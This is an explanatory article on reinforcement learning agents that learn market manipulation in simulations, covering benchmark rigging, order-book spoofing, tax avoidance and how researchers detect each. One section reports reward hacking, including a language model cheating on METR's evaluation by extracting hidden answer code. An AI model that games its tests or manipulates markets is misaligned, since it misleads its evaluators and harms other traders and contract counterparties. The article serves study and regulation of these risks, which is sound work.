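# Learning agents that exploit simulated markets, and how the exploitation is detected

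## What it means for a learning agent to exploit a market

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a number after each one (the reward) and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Researchers have trained such agents to trade shares, set prices and run small businesses in simulated economies, often with no instruction except to make as much money as possible. Some agents have made money in ways that nobody programmed. They have pushed a price that another payment depended on, faked demand, or kept prices high alongside their rivals. Several of these strategies are offences when a person uses them on purpose.

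### One trading agent

For example, an agent might trade a single company's shares. At each step, its situation is whatever it can observe, such as how many shares it holds and whether the price has lately been rising, falling or flat. It picks an action from a list its designers wrote, such as buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The market then moves, and a reward function turns the outcome into a number, the reward, which the agent is trained to maximise. Here, the reward is the change in the agent's wealth over the step, counting cash plus shares at the current price. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training consists of changing that rule.

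A policy that always took the action with the best record so far would soon get stuck, because it would never retry an action that did badly the first time. Designers therefore add exploration by making the agent act at random on some fraction of steps, perhaps one in twenty. Exploration is also how an agent finds strategies that its designers never thought of. After training, researchers commonly switch off both learning and exploration and test the resulting frozen policy, so that they do not mistake a random trial for a learned habit.

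Rewards often arrive late. A share bought today pays off only when the agent sells it. Q-learning, a method from Christopher Watkins's doctoral thesis, handles the delay by storing one number for each action in each situation: an estimate of all the future reward that will follow from taking that action there and choosing well afterwards. The agent needs no model of how its environment works, as Royal Holloway notes in its account of the method's origin. It only needs experience, and after each step it corrects the stored number:

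Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a the action taken, r the reward and s′ the next situation. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the table for any action a′ in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The bracketed term is the gap between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the agent closes.

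Suppose α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The price is flat, and the table gives buying a value of 5.0 and doing nothing a value of 5.2. The agent's policy would be to do nothing, but this is one of its random steps and it buys. It pays 102 for a share whose going price is 100, so the reward is −2. The price then starts to rise, and the highest value in the table for a rising price is 12. The fresh estimate for buying is therefore −2 + 0.9 × 12 = 8.8. This is 3.8 above the old value, and adding a tenth of that difference gives a new value of 5.38. Buying at a flat price now ranks above doing nothing, even though the purchase lost money.

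The table holds no record of *why* the price rose. Good news may have come in at that moment. Or the agent's own purchase may have pushed the price up, or led other traders to expect a rise. The update is the same in every case. If the rise was a coincidence, later purchases will mostly go unrewarded and the value will sink back. If buying really does bring the rise about, the value will hold or climb, and the agent will have learned to spend money on moving the price without anything in the program that represents manipulation as such. (Realistic markets have far too many situations to list, so a neural network usually takes the table's place. The reasoning carries over.)

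### The order book and the simulated market

Many exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, the list of unfilled offers to buy and sell, ranked by price. Suppose buyers are bidding 98 for three shares and 97 for ten more, while sellers are asking 102 for five shares and 104 for twenty. The going price of 100 in the example above is the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, which is why buying at 102 cost the agent 2. An order to buy six shares would take all five at 102 and one at 104. The best offer would then be 104, and the midpoint would rise to 101. Traders call this effect of a trade on the price "price impact".

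An agent can also add its own offers to the list. An offer to buy at 97 changes what everyone else sees even if nobody accepts it, and the agent can cancel it a moment later. Spoofing is the placing of orders one intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Experiments on spoofing rely on agents being able to place and cancel orders in this way.

In a simulation, the learning agent trades mostly against background traders, each following a simple fixed rule. One buys whenever the price falls below its own estimate of what the share is worth, another follows the recent trend, and another trades at random.

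Researchers use simulated markets because the records from real exchanges, though vast, leave out information they need. Public records of orders do not name the trader. An exchange can trace an order to an account, but the account does not show what reward function the software behind it was maximising, or what else the software might have done. The bigger problem is that each trading day happens once, so nobody can rerun it without the suspect algorithm. In a simulation, the researcher can remove the agent, keep the same background traders and random numbers, and measure the agent's effect by comparing the two runs. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, give the same reason for studying tax policy in a simulated economy, because economists lack data on what would have happened otherwise and have few chances to experiment on real countries.

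This clarity requires an invented world, and Zheng's group warns against applying its conclusions to any real economy. The group also criticizes older simulations with hand-written rules because their participants do not adapt. The same criticism applies to background traders. A trader whose rule is to treat every displayed order as genuine will keep doing so however much money it loses.

### What counts as exploitation, and who discovered it

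An unintended exploitative strategy is a profitable behaviour that no designer coded or asked for, and that harms others or defeats the market's purpose. Losing money on a trade is not enough to count as harm. Someone who sells a share to a better forecaster loses money, but the trade helps bring prices into line with what people know and are willing to pay, which is the market's purpose. The loss does count as harm if the seller acted on a false impression that the buyer created.

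"Unintended" refers to what the designers intended. It leaves open whether the agent has intentions of its own, which makes the law hard to apply, because the usual definition of spoofing refers to what a trader intends. A table of Q-values, for example, contains estimates of reward but nothing that is obviously a purpose.

The harder matter is how much of the strategy the designers had already handed over. There are three degrees of discovery.

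At the lowest degree of exploitation, the designers give the agent the abuse as a ready-made action, such as "place a large buy order and cancel it one step later". Training then determines whether and when this action is profitable, which is useful to know, but the designers came up with the abuse, not the agent.

At the middle degree, the agent combined ordinary actions into an abusive sequence. It could only buy, sell, place orders and cancel them, and each of these is harmless on its own. A researcher therefore has to show that the agent learned the sequence and profited from its effect on others.

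At the highest degree, the abuse arose only because several agents learned together, and none would have developed it if trained alone against opponents with fixed rules. The usual candidates are sellers' pricing programs that settle on high prices. The natural check is to retrain one agent among partners that do not learn and see whether the behaviour disappears.

The scale measures how much the agents discovered, not how much harm they did. A ready-made abuse can do more harm than anything a group of agents works out. The boundaries on the scale are also not sharp. If designers give an agent only three possible actions, and one of them is useful only for misleading others, the designers have done much of the discovering themselves.

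### Rewards that go wrong outside markets

Exploiting a market is a special case of a behavior that reinforcement learning researchers have known about for years. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses "specification gaming" for the broad phenomenon, in which an agent satisfies the letter of its objective without achieving the intended outcome, and "reward hacking" for cases where the agent exploits a weakness in the reward or in the measure of success.

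In the best-known example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players. Both the game and the agent were working correctly. DeepMind (2020) explains that the points were meant to encourage the agent on its way to the finish, but they changed which behaviour was optimal.

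The boat's designers did not get what they wanted. But a trading agent that manipulates a price may earn its owners exactly the profit they asked for while strangers bear the loss, so the owners have less reason to look for the manipulation.

The AI Economist simulation comes closer to a market. Its agents gather wood and stone, trade them with one another and build houses to earn coins. Their reward rises with the money they have and falls with the labour they put in. Another learning program, the planner, sets income tax rates, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the agents. Each run lasts ten tax years. An earlier version of the work, also titled *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), reports that the agents alternated between years of high and low income and paid less tax than they would have on a steady income.

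An agent can lower its tax by concentrating its income in one year if the tax schedule charges a lower rate on some higher slice of income. Suppose, for illustration, that the tax is 40 per cent of the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10 per cent of anything above. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in tax, while one that earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 50. The planner's schedules charged lower rates on some higher slices of income, and so did those from a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which the researchers ran for comparison. They saw tax avoidance under both.

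On the scale above, this is an abuse assembled from ordinary actions, since no agent had an action for deferring income. The researchers recognised it by comparing the tax an agent owed with the tax it would have owed had it earned its average income every year, a comparison that is easy to make in a simulation. The 2020 version illustrates this with one episode of the most skilled agent, and in the later version Zheng and colleagues computed the saving over all the episodes they analysed. They also report that they did not observe the behaviour under a stylised version of the United States schedule, where rates only rise with income. This is a weak control by itself, because uneven earnings can never lower the total bill under fixed rates that only rise. A better test is whether incomes vary less under that schedule. Some would not call the behaviour exploitation, since shifting income between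 years can be legal. It does defeat part of the tax's purpose, though the planner's schedule still produced higher social welfare than the Saez formula in these experiments, by over 8 per cent on one measure in the main four-agent world.

Present-day language models do similar things on a larger scale, which makes their ability harder to measure. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR scored cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with an uncertainty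 range of 13 to 11,400) when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. Similarly, nobody can treat a trading agent's profit as a measure of skill before deciding which ways of earning it should count.

An agent can learn to exploit a loophole only if it comes across it during training, however large the reward. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second model judging its answers. Some judges accepted worthless replies as correct, such as a single opening bracket. For each such flaw, the researchers measured before training how often the model produced the reply and how often the judge accepted it, then multiplied the two rates. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation took hold, the flaw with the highest product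 was exploited first. The flaw with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in only six of them.

The unmodified model produced such flawed replies only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers planted them in its earlier training to make them common enough to study. The principle still explains why some abuses are easier to discover than others. When an abuse is one of the agent's available actions, random exploration finds it often. When it takes four particular actions in order, out of ten available, purely random play produces it on average once in 10,000 attempts. Learning can shorten the search if the early moves already earn a little reward, as in the Q-learning example. Otherwise the agent may train for a long time and find nothing.

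Exploitation also depends partly on chance. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes. The step at which cheating became dominant varied substantially, even between repeated runs with the same settings. One simulation in which an agent behaves well is therefore weak evidence that it always would.

### What other traders change

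A trading agent's profits come from other traders, who respond to what they see, unlike the targets in the boat game, which reappear on schedule however often the agent hits them. The agent can therefore profit by changing what other traders see. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) lists covert manipulation of shared environments, such as markets, and direct deception of other agents' decision processes among the threats from interacting AI agents. It also argues that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, so testing each one alone will miss some of the danger. The paper is a research agenda and acknowledges that the threats it describes are not yet widely observed in practice, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

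A self-interested agent does not always harm others. Whether it gains by doing so depends on the market's rules, which the simulation's designers choose. When Zheng and colleagues had people play a version of their simulated economy for real money, some players walled others off from resources or trapped them in corners. The learning agents did not learn to block others. The researchers attributed the difference partly to trade, which they had disabled in the human version. An agent that can buy its neighbour's wood has some reason to let the neighbour gather it.

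Other traders may also adapt, which disrupts the agent's learning. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the method's estimates converge on the right values when the environment's responses follow fixed probabilities. When the other participants are also learning, those probabilities drift, and an agent can easily mistake a rival's exploration for random noise. The value of 12 that made buying attractive in the earlier example could be accurate when the agent stores it and useless a thousand steps later, because the traders who used to follow its purchases have stopped. They could instead learn a response that makes the strategy more profitable. Background traders don't adapt, so a strategy that succeeds against them for a whole simulation might fail quickly against opponents that learn.

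## A trader that moves a benchmark to profit from an outside holding

Some manipulation gives other traders no reason to adapt, because they profit from it. This can happen when a trader accepts losses in one market to move a price that determines a payment somewhere else. That price is often a financial benchmark, a published number that estimates a market value. The S&P 500 is a benchmark for American shares, and LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, estimated the interest rate at which banks could borrow from each other. LIBOR relied on figures that banks reported themselves. After courts convicted several parties of rigging it, regulators and academics pressed for benchmarks calculated from actual trades, although a trader can still move those benchmarks by trading.

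*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) simulated a trader that followed a hand-written rule for moving a benchmark to profit from an outside holding. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added traders that learned their strategies by reinforcement learning.

### How a losing trade can pay

The benchmark in these experiments is the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the total money paid divided by the number of units traded. Suppose a share is worth 100, and traders exchange 20 shares at that price. Another trader then buys five at 104, which raises the VWAP to (20 × 100 + 5 × 104) / 25 = 100.8. The buyer has overpaid by 4 per share and lost 20 in total. But if it also holds a contract that pays 40 times the benchmark, the rise of 0.8 adds 32 to that payment, and the buyer ends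 up 12 ahead. The sellers at 104 gain 20, and whoever pays out on the contract loses 32.

The scheme works here because the contract is large compared with the market. If the other traders had exchanged 95 shares, the same five purchases would have raised the benchmark by only 0.2. That is worth 8 on the contract, so the buyer would have lost 12 overall. The break-even point in this simple case is a total volume of 40 shares, the same as the size of the holding. Real benchmarks can be vulnerable for this reason, since the contracts that depend on a benchmark often cover far more of an asset than the trades that determine it. (A purchase may also push up the price of later trades, which would make the manipulation cheaper than this sum suggests.)

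The Michigan group chose VWAP on theoretical grounds. In *Robust Benchmark Design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2014) compared unbiased weighted averages of prices and found that VWAP is the best of these when the benchmark's administrator cannot detect or deter traders who split up their trades. If a formula gave less weight to large trades, for instance, a manipulator would have a reason to break one large trade into many small ones.

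### The simulated market and the learning agent

Ten background traders and one possible manipulator trade a single security through a limit order book for 10,000 time steps. The security's underlying value fluctuates randomly but tends to return to 100,000. Each trader arrives about 50 times in a run. Each time, it gets an imprecise reading of the underlying value, cancels its old order and offers at random to either buy or sell one unit. Since every trade is for one unit, the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) is the average trade price over the run.

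Each trader also has private reasons for wanting the security, so the simulation adds an extra value to each unit, which shrinks as the trader acquires more. Because these values differ between traders, a trade can benefit both sides. A background trader works out what a unit is worth to it and demands a random profit margin of up to 1,000. It accepts an offer already in the book if that offer would give it a large enough fraction of the margin. Economists call this kind of trader "zero-intelligence".

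The manipulator trades in the same market but also has a holding of 40 units in the benchmark, either positive or negative. Its objective adds the two sources of profit:

total profit = market profit + holding × benchmark

The trader gains from a rise in the benchmark if its outside holding is +40, and from a fall if the holding is −40. The hand-written version shifts a background trader's price by a fixed offset in the profitable direction. With an offset of 2,500, it will pay between 1,500 and 2,500 more than its estimate of a unit's value. With a holding of 40, a benchmark rise of 62.5 (less than a tenth of one per cent) covers an overpayment of 2,500.

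The learning version was trained with deep deterministic policy gradient, which suits actions that are quantities. This method replaces Q-learning's table, which becomes impractical when the action is a price that could be any of thousands of numbers, with two neural networks. The actor takes in the situation and outputs an action, such as how far to raise a bid. The critic estimates the long-run reward from taking that action in that situation, and it learns from experience by much the same correction as Q-learning. Training then uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor, so if a slightly higher bid would raise the estimate, the actor's output moves up a little. The actor always produces the same action in the same situation (hence "deterministic"), so designers add random noise during training to make the agent explore.

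The reward comes long after the action. An overpriced purchase loses the agent money immediately, but any gain on its outside holding depends on the benchmark, which the simulation calculates from everyone's trades only when the market closes. The critic therefore needs many runs to separate the effect of one purchase from the effects of all the others.

Shearer and Rauterberg found that, with both the hand-written and the learned strategies, the manipulator made less from trading and significantly more from the benchmark, and the traders in the market were better off in total. Shearer and colleagues had acknowledged in 2019 that their fixed offset took little account of the state of the market, so it was not necessarily the most effective way to manipulate. Learning addressed this weakness, because a trained agent can vary its bids according to what it observes.

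### Who gains and who loses

The background traders gained as a group because the manipulator bought from them at high prices or sold to them at low ones. An individual trader could still lose, for example if it wanted to buy while the manipulator was pushing prices up. But as a group, they had no reason to avoid or report the manipulator.

The combined profit from trading nevertheless fell. In the example with the 104 purchases, money only changes hands, but in the simulation some traders value units more than others do, so an inflated bid can win a unit that somebody else valued more. The manipulator in effect pays the background traders to end up with holdings they would not otherwise have chosen.

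The largest losses fall on people outside the simulation. Shearer and colleagues assumed that the other party to the benchmark contract, whom they did not model, loses whatever the trader gains. This is a safe assumption for a simple contract. The experiment does not measure wider damage, such as a bank charging its customers the wrong rate because the benchmark did not reflect the actual risk.

### How the researchers recognised the manipulation

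The researchers split the trader's profit into its market and benchmark parts and compared each part across markets with and without manipulation. They needed this comparison because neither a trading loss nor a large benchmark payment is enough to show manipulation. Unskilled traders often lose money, and with the benchmark near 100,000, a holding of 40 pays about 4 million whether or not anyone interferes. With manipulation, the market part fell and the benchmark part rose by more, so the trader was in effect giving up trading profit to move the benchmark.

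Another check is to compare the trader's bids under holdings of opposite sign, one that pays if the benchmark rises and one that pays if it falls. A trader with no interest in moving the benchmark would bid the same in both cases. The check is informative for a learning agent, because its bids can come to depend on the holding only through the reward. It is uninformative for the hand-written manipulator, whose rule already contains the sign of the holding.

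The comparison is fair only if the other traders use strategies that suit each market. Otherwise, part of the difference might come from background traders who are stuck with a poor strategy in one of the two. The 2019 experiment dealt with this by empirical game-theoretic analysis, which uses simulation to find stable combinations of strategies when a market is too complicated to solve with algebra. It works as follows:

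1. The researchers list the strategies each kind of trader may use. Background traders had five, which differed in the fraction of their desired margin that they would settle for (from 10 to 100 per cent). The manipulator had five offsets: 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000. An offset of 0 means no manipulation.
2. They assign a strategy to every trader, run the market at least 50,000 times and record each trader's average profit.
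3. Starting with only a few of the strategies, they look for an equilibrium, a combination in which no trader could earn more by switching alone.
4. They test the strategies they had left out. If a trader would earn more with one of them, they add it and return to step 3. They stop when no switch pays.

Ten background traders can be divided among five strategies in 1,001 ways, and the manipulator's five options bring the total to 5,005 combinations. Running each combination 50,000 times would take about 250 million simulations for a single version of the market. Shearer and colleagues therefore used an approximation in which one background trader can switch strategies alone while the other nine move in three blocks.

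The analysis covered six versions of the market, combining three levels of volatility and information quality with two directions of manipulation. Every version had an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose the offset of 2,500 even though 5,000 was available, so more extreme overpaying evidently did not earn it more.

An equilibrium of this kind is stable only against the listed strategies, and none of the background traders' five options involved looking for a manipulator. Reinforcement learning can search for profitable strategies that nobody listed, and *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2016) applied it to the same general type of market.

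### Was the manipulation unintended?

Shearer and colleagues called their trader a benchmark manipulator and included the holding in its objective, so it is a weak example of an unintended strategy. They state that the trader manipulates in equilibrium only when its gain on the holding exceeds its trading losses. Without the holding, nothing in the reward would offset those losses, so training should remove the manipulation. Retraining the agent with a holding of zero would test this.

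The hand-written manipulator ranks lowest on the previous section's scale of discovery because its designers programmed the manipulation into it. The learning agent ranks in the middle. It had to learn how to combine ordinary orders into the strategy, but its designers had built in the incentive and knew what they were looking for.

Still, a firm could easily write this reward without thinking of manipulation. If it holds benchmark-linked contracts and also trades the underlying asset, it might tell its software to maximise total profit, which is the same sum of market profit and the value of the holding. A cautious firm could reward the software for trading profit alone, but it would then give up legitimate coordination between the two positions. Firms often hold both because one may offset the risk of the other.

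### The problem of intent

American manipulation cases generally depend on the accused's state of mind. To prove price manipulation under the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures and many other derivatives, the government has traditionally had to show that the accused could influence a price, that the price was artificial, that the accused caused the artificial price, and that they specifically intended to cause it. A simulation can provide evidence on the first three points. Software cannot form intent in the legal sense, so to prove the fourth, prosecutors have to look at the people who built or used it.

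An engineer who tells an agent to "bid high whenever we hold the contract" leaves good evidence that the manipulation was deliberate, unlike one who tells it to "maximise total profit". Since 2011, a Commodity Futures Trading Commission rule has also covered reckless manipulation. This rule could help against a firm that deployed a profit-maximising agent after tests had shown that it manipulated the benchmark, though less against a firm that never tested the agent, unless a court decided that failing to test was itself reckless.

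The trades themselves do little to reveal the manipulation, because they are real. The manipulator pays for what it buys and tells nobody anything false, unlike a trader who places orders it plans to cancel. In *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg describe the federal courts as sharply split over whether trading alone can ever be illegal manipulation. When nothing about a purchase is false, only its purpose may distinguish a manipulator from an investor who wants the share.

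Benchmarks could be designed to be harder to move. Shearer and colleagues noted that regulators had set general standards for the governance, data and methods of benchmarks, but had not suggested or required specific features at the level of market mechanics. They doubted that providers would find the best design unprompted, because a widely used benchmark is hard to replace and many benchmarks are by-products that earn their providers little. Their experiment did not identify a better design. It tested only VWAP, and they accepted that more complex formulas might be easier or harder to manipulate. A large enough contract could make it profitable to move even a well-designed benchmark.

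Another option is to judge trading by its effects. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation already does this in part, since regulators can penalise some conduct that produces an artificial price without proving intent. In *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime*, Azzutti considers even this regime too weak to deter manipulation by AI. He proposes new liability rules, more central powers for the European Securities and Markets Authority and a market-based role for "bounty-hunters" in enforcement.

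The main objection to judging manipulation by its effects is that every large purchase moves the price. A pension fund may hold a benchmark-linked contract and buy the underlying shares for ordinary reasons, and its positions would look the same as a manipulator's. Calculating the profit on each position separately could help to tell them apart, since a fund has no reason to overpay for shares repeatedly when its contract would benefit. However, an investigator would need to see both positions, and the contract may be in a different market under a different regulator.

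In February 2025, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that AI agents directed to maximise profits might converge on coordinated market manipulation. His warning concerned agents acting together, whereas a trader can manipulate a benchmark alone. It did not change any rules, and the Federal Reserve does not enforce the Commodity Exchange Act.

Deliberate abuse may turn out to be the more common problem. In WatersTechnology's *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, Wellman argues that people who already manipulate markets will use the latest tools to do it. A learning agent would give them some legal cover, because they could choose a reward that makes manipulation profitable and let training find the strategy, without ever writing an instruction to manipulate.

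## Traders that learn to spoof an order book

A trader who moves a benchmark loses money because it has to buy at high prices or sell at low ones. Spoofing is cheaper because the spoofer moves the price with orders it plans to cancel, which cost almost nothing if nobody accepts them first. But spoofing works only if other traders read the order book and trust it.

### How false orders earn money

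Take the order book from the first section, where buyers bid 98 for three shares and 97 for ten more, and sellers ask 102 for five shares and 104 for twenty. A spoofer might act as follows:

1. It buys the five shares at 102, for a total of 510.
2. It places a bid for 200 shares at 97. The genuine bid at 98 stands ahead of this one, so anyone who wants to sell a share or two will trade with the genuine buyer. The book now shows 213 shares wanted and 20 on offer.
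3. Other traders expect the price to rise, and some of them bid 103 to buy before it does.
4. The spoofer sells them its five shares for 515 and cancels the bid for 200.

The spoofer has made 5. Once the false bid disappears, the price will probably fall back, and whoever paid 103 bears the loss. If nobody had reacted to the bid, the spoofer could have sold only three shares at 98 and the other two at 97, for a loss of 22. A large seller could also arrive before the spoofer cancels the bid, leaving it with up to 200 shares it did not intend to buy.

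Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated this kind of manipulation among 28 or 65 background traders. Some were zero-intelligence traders, as in the benchmark experiments, who ignore other people's orders. The others read the book. They used the record of recent orders to estimate the chance that an order at each price would succeed, and then chose the price with the highest expected profit. For a buyer considering a price P, the estimate is:

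chance of success = favourable orders / (favourable orders + rejected bids at or above P)

For a bid at price P, favourable orders are past bids at or below P that led to a trade, plus offers to sell at or below P. A bid counts as rejected if it waits too long without trading. With six favourable orders and two rejected bids at or above 96, the buyer estimates that a bid of 96 has a 75 per cent chance of trading (six out of eight). If false bids add four more rejections, the estimate drops to 50 per cent, and the buyer has a reason to bid higher. Sellers use a similar formula, in which extra bids give them a reason to ask for more.

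The spoofer in this model kept a false bid for 200 units just below the best genuine bid, in a market where each side of the book held only 12 units on average (30 with the larger population). The false bid never traded, because background traders dealt in single units and the spoofer could react instantly.

Wang and colleagues ran each market twice, with and without the spoofer, and kept everything else the same, including when traders arrived and what they thought the security was worth. They did this 20,000 times for each setting. The spoofer raised prices in every setting. In the smaller market, the combined profit of the traders who read the book fell by 184 on average, while that of the zero-intelligence traders rose by 19. In the larger market, the corresponding changes were a fall of 238 and a rise of 40. The zero-intelligence traders gained because the misled traders offered them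 better prices.

Spoofing added little to the spoofer's own profit. Wang and colleagues gave it a plan to buy one unit at a low price, wait, and sell it at a higher one. Adding the false bid raised the profit from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller market and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger one. The differences were statistically significant, but most of the profit came from prices' tendency to return to their average.

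The researchers tested whether traders would protect themselves by ignoring the book. They let the background traders choose their strategies again, using empirical game-theoretic analysis. Fewer of them read the book once a spoofer was present, but in most settings some still did, because the genuine orders in it remained useful. Wang and colleagues found that an exchange could deter spoofing under some conditions by hiding the best few price levels from everyone, though this also takes information away from honest traders.

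### Manipulation as a ready-made action

In these simulations the spoofer followed a fixed rule. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) had earlier used reinforcement learning to study when a trader would choose to spoof. Its agent manages a portfolio of two futures contracts in a rising market. Each possible portfolio is a square on a small grid, and the agent moves between squares by buying and selling until it reaches a target. An obstacle on one square represents a contract that too few people are willing to trade.

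The agent has four honest actions (buying or selling either contract), a manipulative version of each, and the option of doing nothing. A single "manipulative buy" action places a large false sell order, cancels it and buys at the resulting lower price. On the grid, this moves the obstacle out of the agent's way.

This is the lowest degree of discovery on the first section's scale. The grid contains no other traders for the agent to deceive, so the designers built both the abuse and its success into it. Training can only show when the abuse is worth its costs. That suited Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, who wanted to identify the incentives that make manipulation attractive so that regulators could change them. Training in this grid gives no evidence that an agent would come up with spoofing by itself.

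### When manipulation is the best strategy

In *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) worked out mathematically when manipulation is the most profitable strategy. Under those conditions, any algorithm good enough to find the best strategy will learn to manipulate. García Arenas (2025) gives a more general version in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*.

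The algorithm works for a market maker, a trader who offers both to buy and to sell and earns the spread, which is the gap between the best bid and the best offer. At each step it observes how many shares it holds and which way the book tilts:

tilt = (shares wanted at the best bid − shares offered at the best ask) / (the sum of the two)

The book is buy-heavy if the tilt is above 1/3, sell-heavy if it is below −1/3, and otherwise neutral. The algorithm can place an order to buy or sell one share at the best price, place a large order that it cancels before the next step, buy or sell one share immediately, or do nothing. Its reward is:

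reward = change in wealth − α × (shares held)²

The number α sets how large a penalty the market maker receives for inventory, meaning any holding of shares above or below zero. With α at 0.001, the penalty at each step is 0.004 for holding two shares and 0.009 for three.

Suppose the market maker holds two Apple shares and wants to sell one, but the book is sell-heavy. In Nasdaq data for April 2023, a sell order at the best price had a 4.5 per cent chance of trading within half a second when the book was sell-heavy and a 9.3 per cent chance when it was buy-heavy. The market maker might therefore place a large buy order to tilt the book towards buying, then offer its share one step later. The risk is that somebody sells to it first, leaving it with three shares. A buy order in a sell-heavy book had an 11.2 per cent chance of trading.

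A market maker with a high α will not risk having the large order trade, and above a certain α the algorithm never manipulates. One with a lower α will accept that risk. It may even prefer that the large order trade, because it can then sell the extra share in a buy-heavy book and earn the whole spread. García Arenas uses "spoofing" only for cases where the market maker would prefer the large order not to trade. Manipulation also stops being profitable as the spread approaches zero, because selling immediately then costs almost nothing.

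To state the conditions, let S be the chance that a one-share sell order trades within one step and B the chance that a buy order does, with the tilt of the book in brackets. García Arenas requires that:

1. S is highest in a buy-heavy book and lowest in a sell-heavy one, and B is the reverse.
2. S(buy-heavy) is greater than B(buy-heavy).
3. B(sell-heavy) is greater than S(sell-heavy).
4. A large buy order makes a buy-heavy book more likely at the next step, and the other two tilts less likely, than they would be without it. A large sell order does the same for a sell-heavy book.
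5. S(buy-heavy) and B(sell-heavy) are close to each other.

For the fifth condition, if S(buy-heavy) is the larger of the two, the difference must be less than

[B(sell-heavy) − M] × [P(neutral | t) − κ/2] / [P(buy-heavy | t) − κ/2]

both when the current tilt t is buy-heavy and when it is neutral. M is the larger of S(neutral) and B(neutral). P(neutral | t) is the chance that the book will be neutral at the next step if the market maker places no large order, and κ is the chance that a large order fails to produce the intended tilt. A mirror-image limit applies if B(sell-heavy) is larger.

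When all five conditions hold, then for some range of α, the market maker's best strategy is to manipulate the book if it owns shares and the book is sell-heavy, or if it has sold shares it does not own and the book is buy-heavy. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so manipulation may still be the best strategy in a market that fails them.

Cartea and colleagues checked Apple, Amazon and Intel shares at intervals of five seconds, one second and half a second, and all nine combinations of share and interval passed. However, they assumed for this test that a large order always tilts the book, so they did not test the fourth condition against the data. The records show that traders respond to the tilt of the book, much of which may come from genuine orders, but not that they would respond as strongly to one large order that disappears within half a second. The result also assumes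 that the algorithm finds the best strategy, which training does not guarantee.

García Arenas calls the individual actions innocuous, because a large order brings no advantage unless the next action exploits the tilt. This is only partly convincing, because the model lets at most one share of a large order trade. The order therefore has the same immediate payoff as a one-share order, and the only reason to choose it is to tilt the book. García Arenas accepts that a market maker who was not manipulating would never use it. The designers thus supplied the false order, and the algorithm had to discover how to exploit the tilt, which places the study between the lowest and middle degrees of discovery.

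The researchers also simulated two market makers with Amazon data. When both algorithms learned while trading, each came to exploit the tilts that the other created. In baseline runs with half-second steps, a market maker with an α of 0.0001 manipulated about 27 times in 50 steps when it started with no shares, while a more tolerant one, with an α of 0.00001, did so 14.5 times. When both started with four shares, the more tolerant one manipulated more than twice as often as the other. A low α makes manipulation attractive in more situations, but how often it happens evidently also depends on the starting position.

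### An agent that learned from profit alone

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained an agent that had no single action for faking demand. The simulated market contained 500 zero-intelligence traders and 500 value traders (who compare the price with their own estimate of the share's value). It also contained ten fast traders, who predict short-term price movements from the order book and were the only traders a false bid could mislead.

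Byrd first tested the market with a hand-written spoofer that followed the steps in the example above. Over 1,160 simulated days, with many settings for the false orders, the traders who read the order book lost money and the other traders gained slightly. Byrd suggests that the order-book readers had been profiting from the slower traders and no longer could.

The learning agent then took the spoofer's place, with six possible actions:

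- buy a set number of shares immediately;
- place a bid for a set number of shares slightly below the current price;
- sell all its shares;
- cancel its unfilled orders;
- cancel its bid and place a new one near the current price;
- do nothing.

The agent observed a few yes-or-no variables, such as whether it held shares, whether selling now would reach its profit target and whether the market had moved since it placed its last bid. Its reward was the profit or loss in dollars whenever it sold its shares, minus a small fee for each message to the exchange. Byrd trained it with Q-learning over ten simulated days, then evaluated it over ten more.

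The agent made an average of $23,644 a day with bids of 750 shares, $120,997 with bids of 1,500 and $61,764 with bids of 2,500. For comparison, Byrd had written two fixed rules that used the same actions. The honest rule made $517 a day and the spoofing rule made $48,627.

The agent kept only a small part of what the readers lost. Gains and losses in Byrd's profit figures cancel out almost exactly if the figures are averages per trader, with the fastest reader listed separately. If so, the ten readers together lost about $7 million a day when the agent's bids were for 2,500 shares. The agent received less than 1 per cent of that, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand slower traders.

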